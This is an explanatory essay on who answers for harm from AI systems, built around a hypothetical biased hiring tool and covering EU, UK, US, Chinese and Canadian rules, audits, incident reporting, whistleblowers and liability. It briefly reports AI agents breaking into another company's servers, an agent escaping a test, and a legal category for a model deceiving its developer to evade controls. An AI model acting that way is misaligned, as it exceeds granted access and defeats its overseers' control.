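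The delay does give firms time to prepare. A European standard for the quality management system, EN 18286, came out only in July 2026 (BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026)). A standard makes compliance cheaper and more uniform, but it also makes it easier for a firm to buy template policies and just change the company name. That risk is greater with hiring tools because the provider can assess its own product without an outside inspector. To learn whether a hiring tool treats people fairly, a regulator would have to look at the results or run some CVs through the tool, because the documents only show whether the software company has a testing procedure.

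### Four roles inside an AI company

Duties for "the provider" still leave open who in the company has to do the work. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for companies that make general-purpose AI models, deals with this in the part on systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers such as major accidents, help with making weapons, or loss of control over the model. Under Commitment 8, companies that sign must allocate four responsibilities:

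- **Oversight:** a committee of the board, or another independent body, supervises how the company manages these risks.
- **Ownership:** the executives who run research or product development manage the risks that their own work creates, and pass specific tasks down to the managers below them.
- **Support and monitoring:** a different executive, such as a chief risk officer, helps with risk assessments and checks on them.
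- **Assurance:** an internal auditor or similar person, with outside help where appropriate, tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate.

The head of research cannot also be the chief risk officer. Thompson recommended the same separation of conflicting duties for government departments. The separation also prevents everyone else from ignoring safety once the company appoints a safety team, because the executive who wants to release the model owns the risk of releasing it and cannot hand that risk to a colleague whose job is to check.

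The code also requires boards to ensure that people in these roles have enough money, staff, information and computing power. Companies must promote a "healthy risk culture" as well. Suggested signs of one include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against employees who take information about systemic risks to the authorities.

The cost is modest for a large company, which probably already has a risk officer and an audit committee, and smaller firms may use simpler arrangements. But a company could draw up an organisation chart that satisfies the code and carry on as before. The company chooses the people itself, and no outside body approves them or can penalise them personally under the code. The wording is also open to dispute. Published more than a year after the code, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation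 in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) aims to explain how companies should read Commitment 8, and describes the four roles as the part most in need of clarification.

The code also has limited legal weight. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that a provider may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, but following it does not discharge the provider's duty, and only formally published standards create a legal presumption of compliance. Commitment 8 would not help the applicant in the hiring example anyway, because the four roles are not meant to deal with the kind of bias that keeps her from getting an interview.

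### Named managers in British finance

In British financial regulation, the named people answer to someone outside the firm. After banks failed in the financial crisis and it proved very difficult to hold individual executives responsible, Parliament created the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which started in 2016. Anyone taking one of the most senior jobs needs a regulator's approval, and a written statement sets out what that person is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Below this level, firms must certify each year that staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs.

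A manager cannot easily say that the problem belonged to another department, because the regulator has a document that names the manager. A specialist quoted by GRIP, a publication on financial regulation, says that directors lose interest when they hear about fines for companies but "sit up and pay attention" when they could be fined themselves.

Very few senior managers have been fined under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR). By September 2020 the Financial Conduct Authority had opened 34 investigations under the regime, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine, although the rules covered almost 50,000 firms (MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years*). GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* reports that there had still been only one fine after about seven years. Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays,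 received that fine of £642,430 in 2018 after he tried to find out who wrote an anonymous letter of complaint.

These figures don't show that the regime failed, because the threat of fines may have made managers behave better. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) states that the regime is "widely regarded" as having made firms safer, though the PRA, which supervises banks and insurers, is one of the two regulators that run it. The count may also be low because cases are hard to prove. The original legislation required managers to prove that they had acted reasonably, but Parliament replaced this rule in May 2016, two months after the regime began, so the regulator has to prove that they had not.

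A case closer to AI is that of Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, whom the PRA fined £81,620 in April 2023. In 2018 the bank had moved its customers to a new computer platform run by a supplier in the same corporate group, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The PRA found that Abarca had not done enough to make sure the supplier was ready. He had accepted its assurances without enough checking, and he was held responsible for that even though he hadn't written the software and could not have been expected to inspect it line by line. A bank executive who buys an AI system could make the same mistake. The Financial Conduct Authority has been looking at how senior managers can meet their duties when their firms use AI, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

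The regime has also produced a lot of paperwork, mostly below the top level. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports large firms' complaints that annual certification means thousands of individual assessments. Several respondents called the certificate a formality that adds little to what firms record anyway. The government intends to remove certification from the statute, let firms make some senior appointments without prior approval, and halve the regime's overall burden. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reported that the bill was before the House of Lords in July 2026.

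Many of the 58 responses came from firms and trade associations that bear the costs, so it is not surprising that they want to cut them. Their complaint is still believable, because a firm that has to reassess the same employee every year will usually confirm that the employee is still suitable. A minority of respondents argued that certification encourages individual accountability among people below the top. The regulators have been firmer about the top jobs. They had allowed firms to cover an unexpected vacancy for 12 weeks with someone the regulators had not approved. Several firms asked for about twice as long, but the PRA refused because an empty post is also a gap in accountability. The PRA also made the stand-ins subject to the same conduct rules as permanent managers.

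An AI law could copy the strict part without the annual certificates. In the hiring example, the employer would give one director written responsibility for recruitment software, with the authority to suspend it. That director could not answer the applicant's complaint by blaming the recruiter. But the company could create a moral crumple zone higher up if it gave the title to someone who cannot stop a purchase the chief executive wants. The test of reasonable steps helps because it depends on what this person could actually have done.

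### One company that answers for the car

With driverless cars, lawmakers can go further and make one company responsible in advance, as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does. Before a car can legally drive itself, the government must authorise it and designate an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer. This company must show that it is of good repute, has enough money and can do the job. It is then responsible for how the car drives itself, even if other companies made the cameras or wrote the code. Regulators can fine it, order it to correct a problem, or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding safety information from them, or giving them false safety information, is a crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

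The Act calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, she generally cannot be prosecuted for how it drives, such as speeding or running a red light. She is still responsible for things like insurance and children's seat belts. She must also be fit to take over if the car signals her to, and she becomes responsible for the driving again once the time allowed for taking over has run out.

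This directly addresses the moral crumple zone, though it would not have protected either driver in the earlier cases. Rafaela Vasquez was supervising a test car, and George McGee had to watch the road while using Autopilot, so neither vehicle would have qualified as self-driving. Under the Act, somebody must decide beforehand whether a car counts as self-driving. A company cannot let customers believe that a car drives itself and then, after a crash, say they should have been paying attention. The Act makes it an offence to market a car in a way that could confuse people about whether it is self-driving.

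The protection depends on how the car hands over control. If a car asked for help two seconds before a collision and the law then treated the person as the driver, that person would again be blamed for a crash they had little chance of preventing. The Act therefore requires enough warning, and much will depend on how regulators define "enough". Designation also makes the chosen company answer for parts it did not make, a burden it will pass on to suppliers through contracts, and the financial test may keep small developers out. The process could become a formality if officials mostly read the company's own safety documents. The main safeguard against this is regulators' power to investigate cars already on the road. The government planned to have the whole system running in the second half of 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

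California requires a permit for driverless cars, but for years its traffic law had no good way to deal with one that broke an ordinary rule. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a car belonging to Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, after it made an illegal U-turn. There was no driver to ticket, so they reported the violation to the company. Since July 2026, state law has let officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles.

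The notice is useful because it creates a record at the department that controls the permit, even though it is not a fine. Waymo has reason to fear these notices because California has shown that it will restrict a permit holder. On 11 November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. The state could act without first identifying the engineer at fault, which is a large advantage over a criminal trial.

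Restrictions can reduce safety as well as hurt the company. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. If that is right, passengers who switch to human-driven cars on the freeway may be worse off. But the figure is an average over all kinds of road, so we can infer little from it about construction closures. California let the cars keep running on city streets, which seems a reasonable compromise.

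This would be harder to do for the hiring tool. A car has an identifiable company behind it, and a police officer can see it make an illegal turn, but no officer watches a tool rank CVs. A law could still make the software company answer for every ranking, whatever model it used, and the applicant would then know where to complain. But the law would have to leave the employer responsible for how it used the ranking, because the software company does not decide how many people get an interview.

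### China's ethics committees

The other approach is to make people assess the risks before they begin. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found at least one provision on risk assessment in 16 of the 20 jurisdictions, but 46% of these provisions gave the task to a public authority rather than to anyone it regulates.

In April 2026, China's industry ministry and nine other agencies issued trial measures that make organisations responsible for getting their own AI work ethically reviewed. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) translates the measures in full. Universities, companies and others whose AI work may raise ethical risks must set up a committee that includes experts in technology, ethics and law, or use an outside service centre. The person in charge of a project applies with a description of its data,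 algorithms and expected users, a risk assessment, and an emergency plan. A full review requires at least five members to be present. They consider, among other things, whether the training data and algorithm are reasonable, whether users can intervene, and whether logs make every stage traceable.

The committee has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. After approval, it must in most cases review the project again at least once a year, and it can suspend the work. Three kinds of project also need a second review by experts organised by the authorities: human-machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; systems able to influence public opinion or mobilise people; and highly autonomous decision-making systems used where safety or health is at risk. These projects may skip the second review if another licensing procedure already covers ethics.

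A hiring tool would probably go only to its developer's own committee for review. The committee could usefully ask whether the scoring scheme penalises career breaks, and nobody at the company could later say that the issue had never come up. But the committee's members work for the company that wants to sell the tool, or are at least chosen by it. Under the measures, organisations must let committees work independently, and a service centre may not do both the first and second review of the same project. The measures do not require committees to publish their decisions, so an outsider cannot easily find out whether a committee has ever rejected anything.

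The final text is also a little weaker on accountability than the draft of August 2025. The draft, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), required logs good enough to identify the stage where a problem arose and the "responsible parties". The final version calls for traceability across the whole chain but omits that wording, and it drops "strengthening accountability" from its list of general principles. The measures set no penalties of their own, but breaches can lead to penalties under existing laws, such as those on data security and personal information. This gives China's committees more legal backing than the 2021 norms had.

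### Canada's questionnaire

Canada has tried a similar idea inside government for longer. Since April 2020, its Directive on Automated Decision-Making has required federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they use a system to make, or help make, administrative decisions about people. The assessment is an online questionnaire about the decision, the data and the people affected, and its score places the system at one of four levels. The system may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher ones, where other requirements, such as outside review and staff training, also become stricter. The department must publish the assessment's result.

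The questionnaire takes 15% off a department's raw risk score if the department earns at least 80% of the available points for measures that reduce risk. The third level starts above 50%, so a system for screening grant applications with a raw score of 58% would fall into it. The deduction would lower that score to about 49%, and the department would no longer need a human to make the final decision. That may be justified if the measures work, but the department fills in the questionnaire itself, and a few generous answers about consultation and testing could earn the same deduction.

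Publication is the main check on this, but compliance has been poor. By spring 2024, four years after the requirement began, departments had published only around 20 assessments. By then, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University in Ontario had found about 300 uses of AI and automation across the federal government. Many of those were outside the directive because they were older, experimental or did not make decisions about individuals, but outsiders could not tell which projects were exempt and which were missing a required assessment.

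Canada's assessment takes little work compared with building the system, perhaps a few days for people who should already know the answers. It is most useful when done early enough to change the design. A department that completes it the week before launch has a strong incentive to find that the risk is low. A published questionnaire also does not show whether the system later behaved as its owners predicted.

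## How can outsiders find out who did what?

Outsiders cannot learn what an AI system did without records made while it was running. A forum that lacks these records can ask questions but cannot check the answers.

### What the hiring tool would have to record

Suppose the applicant was rejected in January, the software company switched to a newer language model in February, and she complained in March. An investigator runs her CV through the tool, which now ranks her 12th. The company can truthfully say that its tool rates her highly. To explain why the tool ranked her 140th in January, the investigator has to reconstruct it as it was then.

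| Record | What it could reveal | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model and scoring scheme | Whether an update has changed the ranking | Model firm, software company |
| Settings, such as filters | Whether the employer excluded her postcode | Software company, employer |
| The CV as the tool received it | Whether the software lost a page or misread a date | Software company |
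| Her score, rank and any reasons displayed | What the recruiter saw | Software company, employer |
| Who opened the CV, when, and what they did next | Whether any person considered her | Employer |
| Test results, and who approved the release | What each firm knew beforehand | Each firm, for its own part |

The tool has to save its output at the time, because running it again may not reproduce the result. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the same CV can get different scores on different days. An investigator with the January version should run the CV through it many times and count how often the CV misses the top 20.

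Three companies hold these records, so each application also needs a reference number that all of them use. That takes some planning, because firms in this industry often document little about whose products they depend on, as Hopkins and colleagues observe. A company under investigation could also edit its own log. One protection is to send an outside body a digital fingerprint of each day's file, which is a short code that stops matching if anyone changes the file later and doesn't reveal the file's contents.

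The Alan Turing Institute wants reviewers to be able to test the running system as well as read about it. Here they could submit pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break. They would learn more about the scoring scheme this way than from one applicant's log. Even a complete log would show that the recruiter had the CV open for four seconds, but not whether she read it.

The EU's AI Act will require some of these records. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, shows that providers of high-risk systems must keep technical documents for ten years after a system goes on sale. If the system's automatic logs are under their control, they must also keep those for a period that suits the system's purpose, with the same six-month minimum as deployers. After seven months, an investigator might still be able to read how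 the tool was supposed to work but not what it did with this applicant. The period for logs is shorter because a hiring tool's logs are full of personal information, which data protection law discourages keeping for long.

An authority that gives its reasons can demand both the documents and the logs, and must treat them as confidential. The applicant cannot demand either under these provisions. Article 86 will generally let her ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision, but she would have to trust the explanation.

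### Internal and independent audits

An audit systematically checks a system and the records about it against some standard. The usual starting point for audits by a company's own staff is *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom then worked at Google. In the process it describes, auditors begin before release by asking what the system is for and whom it could hurt. They map who is building which part, collect the team's documents, and test the system, including with inputs chosen to make it fail. Finally, they compare the results with the company's stated principles, and managers decide whether to release, fix or drop the system.

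Internal auditors can see training data and unfinished versions that a company would rarely show outsiders, and they can raise a problem while it is still easy to fix. But like the members of China's ethics committees, they usually work for the company under review, which can keep their report private. Raji and colleagues therefore intended internal audits to complement outside ones.

An outside auditor is supposed to have no stake in the result, but the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose next year's contract by finding too much. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), though with factories rather than software. They worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors,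 paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of who pays the auditor. A smokestack reading also has a right answer that a second inspector can check, which is less true of a judgment that a hiring tool is fair. The experiment is still a good reason to have someone other than the employer pick the auditor.

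### New York City's Local Law 144

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results online, and notify candidates.

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Suppose the 300 applicants in the hiring example were 180 men and 120 women, and 14 men and 6 women got the 20 interviews. The men's rate is 7.8% and the women's is 5%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.64. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But if two of the men's interviews had gone to women instead, the ratio would have been 1. One vacancy provides far too little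 data for a reliable ratio, and the city lets employers pool data with other customers of the same vendor. Pooling makes the ratio more stable but less informative about any one employer.

The audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so a penalty for a career break would show up only if it affected one of those groups more than another. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and the published audits omitted a fifth of the impact ratios for this reason, mostly for indigenous groups. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for an audit company that sells software for complying with the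 law, also criticize the law's choice of measures, its coverage of demographic groups and the reliability of the data.

The law relies on publicity, in the hope that applicants will avoid bad tools and employers will stop buying them. It doesn't forbid biased tools or set a minimum ratio. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits in late 2023 as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 with vacancies in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. The students found the search frustrating, and none of the audits contained enough information to help someone decide whether to apply.

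The study can't establish that 95% of these employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used such a tool. Others may have sent their notices by email, which the law allows, or put the audit where no student found it. The largest difficulty is that the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two employers use identical software, it's therefore possible that only one will need an audit, depending on how each describes its own procedure. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

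The employer in the hiring example interviews the top 20 names on a list, so the audit requirement ought to apply. But its policy tells recruiters to use their own judgment, and it could cite that policy to argue that the ranking is only one of several factors. The policy that makes the recruiter formally responsible may therefore also exempt the employer from an audit. An outsider who finds no audit on the employer's website can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law. The researchers call this condition "null compliance".

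The results that employers did publish look suspiciously good. Only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but people in the audit industry told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then didn't post it. One employer posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 and later took it down, and the researchers could not establish why.

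An employer with a bad result has a financial reason not to publish it. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500. A published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination case worth much more.

New York City could have investigated, but its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection waited for complaints. In December 2025, the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's first two years of enforcement and called the system "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' posted audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential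 problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The 17 were only potential breaches, and a review of posted audits doesn't cover employers that posted none. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Both would help with null compliance, because an inspector who watches a recruiter at work can see how much the recruiter relies on the ranking. DLA Piper, which advises employers on such laws, expects stricter enforcement.

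### Reporting serious incidents

Yearly audits are too slow when a system has already hurt someone, so newer laws require companies to report certain harms as soon as they learn of them.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. These are incidents that lead to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider normally has 15 days to report, but ten if someone may have died, and two for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread breach, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. It may send an incomplete report first, and must then investigate. A deployer that discovers an incident must tell the provider. Freshfields' *EU AI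 Act unpacked 30* explains that the deployer takes over the provider's duties if it gets no answer within 24 hours. This rule is a sensible answer to the problem of many hands, since the deployer can't use the provider's silence as an excuse.

The applicant's rejection alone would probably not count as a serious incident, but evidence that the tool unlawfully marked down women across hundreds of vacancies might. The 15 days start when a company becomes aware of the incident, though, and a company that never compares its results for men and women may never find out.

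California and New York have passed laws about a much smaller set of systems, the "frontier" models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's has been in force since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both use nearly the same list of "critical safety incidents". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces California's list, which includes losing control of a model, or having its internal parameters stolen or tampered with, if someone dies or is injured as a result. The list also includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident of certain kinds that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The last item is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes such a catastrophe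 materially more likely.

| | EU, Article 73 | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Urgent cases | 10 days or 2 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same as California |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching a provider's main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
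| In force | December 2027 for hiring tools, in practice | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU's maximum fine applies to failure to set up a reporting procedure, which is one of the provider's main duties. National law sets the penalties for other breaches. California's $1 million fine is small for the companies that can incur it, because they must have annual revenue above $500 million, which makes the fine less than 0.2% of their revenue.

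New York's deadline is also stricter because it can start earlier. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers an incident. In the version on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, so it is harder to delay the report by leaving the internal investigation unfinished. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, a new state office will receive the reports and can make rules requiring further information after an incident.

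Both state definitions are narrow. The Hugging Face intrusion raises the question of whether they cover an AI agent that breaks into another company's servers but physically hurts nobody. Neither definition covers biased hiring.

The reports also go to officials, not the public. Both states exempt them from public-records requests and plan yearly summaries without company names, beginning in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. California's lawmakers and governor may see individual reports, but trade secrets may be removed first (CalMatters, 2025). Injured people get little direct help. New York's law creates no right to sue and still lets a developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm.

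### Protection for staff who speak up

Some of what outsiders need to know isn't recorded in any log or report, and they can learn it only from employees. California's law protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the frontier law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own superiors or a colleague with the power to investigate. Their employer may not punish them for reporting or make them sign away the right to do so. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share reports with directors every quarter, except that a director accused in a report does not receive it.

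In court, a dismissed employee has to show only that their report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed them anyway. Without this rule, the employee would have to prove the company's motive from documents that the company holds.

Other staff rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that SB 53's safety requirements are now binding, so a company that violates them is breaking the law and the general protection applies. Before SB 53, an employee who revealed that a company had ignored its own safety policy might have been revealing only a broken promise, not illegal conduct. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions of its own, judging by the differences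 listed in Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to classify a case. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

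The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for the way he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and according to the researchers' letter, he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. In the letter, addressed to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

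Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Both accounts could be true, since the researchers could have broken a rule about information while doing safety work. Companies need such rules because careless sharing could expose customers' data or an unrepaired security weakness. But outside investigators depend on frank answers from staff, who may be less frank if they think they could lose their jobs for talking, whatever OpenAI's actual reason was.

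California's new protections might not cover the conversations with METR, even if Korbak's account is correct. The law lists who employees can safely report to, and private evaluators are not on the list. Legislators could add evaluators that the company has brought in. They could also require a written agreement, before an investigation starts, on what staff may share. This would protect the company's secrets, and employees wouldn't have to guess what they are allowed to say.

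### Trade secrets and weak audits

Disclosure can sometimes give away trade secrets, as companies object, but most of the people who ask questions don't need the secrets. The applicant needs her score, the criteria and the name of whoever can reverse the decision, and none of that would let a competitor copy the tool. A regulator may need the model itself, and can examine it in confidence, as the EU's rules provide. The harder problem is that the company usually decides first what counts as a secret. California's rule for the safety documents that developers publish is a reasonable compromise. A developer may remove trade secrets, but must keep the full version for five years. It must also describe and justify the removals as far as it safely can, though somebody still has to check that the justifications are honest.

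The security objection is stronger, because a report that explains exactly how an agent escaped from a test could help someone repeat the escape. This is a good reason to restrict the technical details until the developer has fixed the weakness, as software companies do with ordinary security flaws, but not to conceal that the incident happened or which company's model was involved.

Critics say audits certify very little, and New York City's experience supports them. An employer there can decide that the law doesn't apply to it, choose its own auditor, and publish a good result or withhold a bad one. Even a perfect ratio would not show that the tool treated a particular applicant fairly. The city could fix much of this by assigning auditors, keeping all results in one public register, and requiring employers that decide the law doesn't apply to them to say so and explain why.

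Audits are also useful as evidence, even when they mean little as certificates. Once an audit has found bias in its tool, a software company can no longer say it didn't know, and a court could order it to hand the audit over. But this gives companies a reason not to look for bias. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body has offered employers protection from liability for results they publish under a local law. If a company publishes a bad result and promptly corrects the tool, lawmakers could shield it from extra penalties while still letting the people it had already rejected claim compensation.

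## Who pays for the harm?

Even with an audit showing that a tool was biased, an applicant gets no compensation unless a legal rule requires someone to pay her. The details vary between countries, but four kinds of rule could apply to harm from AI, and each would require her to prove something different.

### What a victim has to prove

Under negligence law, people pay only for harm they cause through carelessness. A victim has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and caused her loss as a result. With AI, carelessness is expensive to prove. To show that the software company should have tested whether its tool penalized career breaks, the applicant would need to know what the company did test and what competent companies usually test.

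Under product liability, a maker has to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it took care. It is easy to call a snapped brake cable defective, but harder to say when a language model is, because even a good one gives some wrong answers. In the United States, a victim who claims that a product's design was defective usually has to describe a safer design that the maker could reasonably have used. Much of the argument is then about what a careful maker would have done, as in a negligence case.

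The purest form of strict liability doesn't require a defect. A company that blasts rock with explosives pays for the damage however carefully it worked, and the victim has to prove only that the blast caused the damage. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for a similar rule for operators of high-risk AI systems, but the European Commission left it out of its later proposals.

The law can also make one person pay for another's wrong. If a delivery driver carelessly runs someone over on his round, his employer has to compensate the victim, even if the employer trained and supervised him well. This rule is hard to apply to software, because a program cannot commit a wrong in law. The rule can apply, though, when one company does part of another's work.

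| Rule | Victim must prove | Victim need not prove | Main difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Duty, carelessness, causation and loss | A defect | The evidence of carelessness is inside the company |
| Product liability | Defect, causation and a loss the law covers | Carelessness | Deciding what counts as a defect |
| Pure strict liability | Causation and loss | Carelessness or a defect | Showing which system caused the loss |
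| Liability for agents | The agent's wrong, and that the agent was acting for the defendant | The defendant's own fault | Software is not a legal person |

### A fault that no customer would pay to fix

Who pays also affects whether anyone prevents the harm. Suppose an AI model has a fault that would cost its developer 2 million to fix. A hundred companies have deployed the model, and each can expect to lose 50,000 because of the fault. Their losses total 5 million, so the fix would save 3 million overall. But no single company would spend 2 million to avoid losing 50,000. They could contribute 20,000 each, but a company that refused would still benefit from the fix, and the companies may not know of one another. If its contracts leave these losses with customers, the developer has little reason to fix the fault unless customers can find and switch to a better model.

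The loss therefore has to reach the developer. Under strict liability the developer would owe 5 million, so it would rather spend the 2 million on the precaution. Negligence should lead to the same result. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. Here the precaution costs 2 million and would prevent an expected loss of 5 million.

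If the fix costs 6 million, it is not worth making under either rule, but the rules differ on who pays for the harm. A strictly liable developer would pay out 5 million and probably raise its prices to cover the cost. Under negligence, the developer has done nothing wrong, so the victims bear the loss.

This calculation assumes that everyone who loses money makes a claim and wins. A developer will compare the 2 million cost of the fix with what it expects to pay in claims, so the fix is worthwhile only if at least 40% of the losses lead to successful claims. If only a quarter do, the developer pays 1.25 million and saves money by leaving the fault alone. Rules about evidence can therefore matter as much as the choice between negligence and strict liability.

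Sometimes the deployers can prevent the harm more cheaply than the developer. If each could avoid its loss by spending 5,000 on a better configuration, the total cost would be 500,000, a quarter of the cost of the developer's fix. If the developer always had to pay for the whole loss, the deployers would have no reason to spend that money. Most legal systems deal with this by reducing a claimant's compensation if the claimant was also careless.

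### The airline's chatbot

Companies have tried several ways to avoid bearing such losses. Air Canada, for example, tried to blame its chatbot. In 2022 the chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that customers could apply for a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused him the refund. It then argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", as quoted by the security expert Schneier (2026) in *AI and Liability*.

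British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

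The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. A small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind other courts, and the facts were unusually simple. The airline ran the chatbot, the mistake was easy to see, and Moffatt had kept a screenshot. Schneier would apply the same principle widely, treating AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. That would give most victims someone to sue, but it would not by itself shift the loss to the developer that could fix the fault.

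California has since passed a related law, AB 316, which took effect in January 2026. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend themselves by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, what they could have foreseen, and other people's fault.

AB 316 does less than its supporters might hope. It stops a developer in a negligence case from arguing that it owes nothing because the machine acted by itself. But the developer can still argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen what the machine did, and may use much of the same evidence to do so. The victim still has to prove the rest of her claim, and AB 316 does not determine how the developer and the deployer should split the damages.

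### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells human resources software, for discrimination. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and that all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Workday argued that the federal laws he relied on cover employers, not software vendors.

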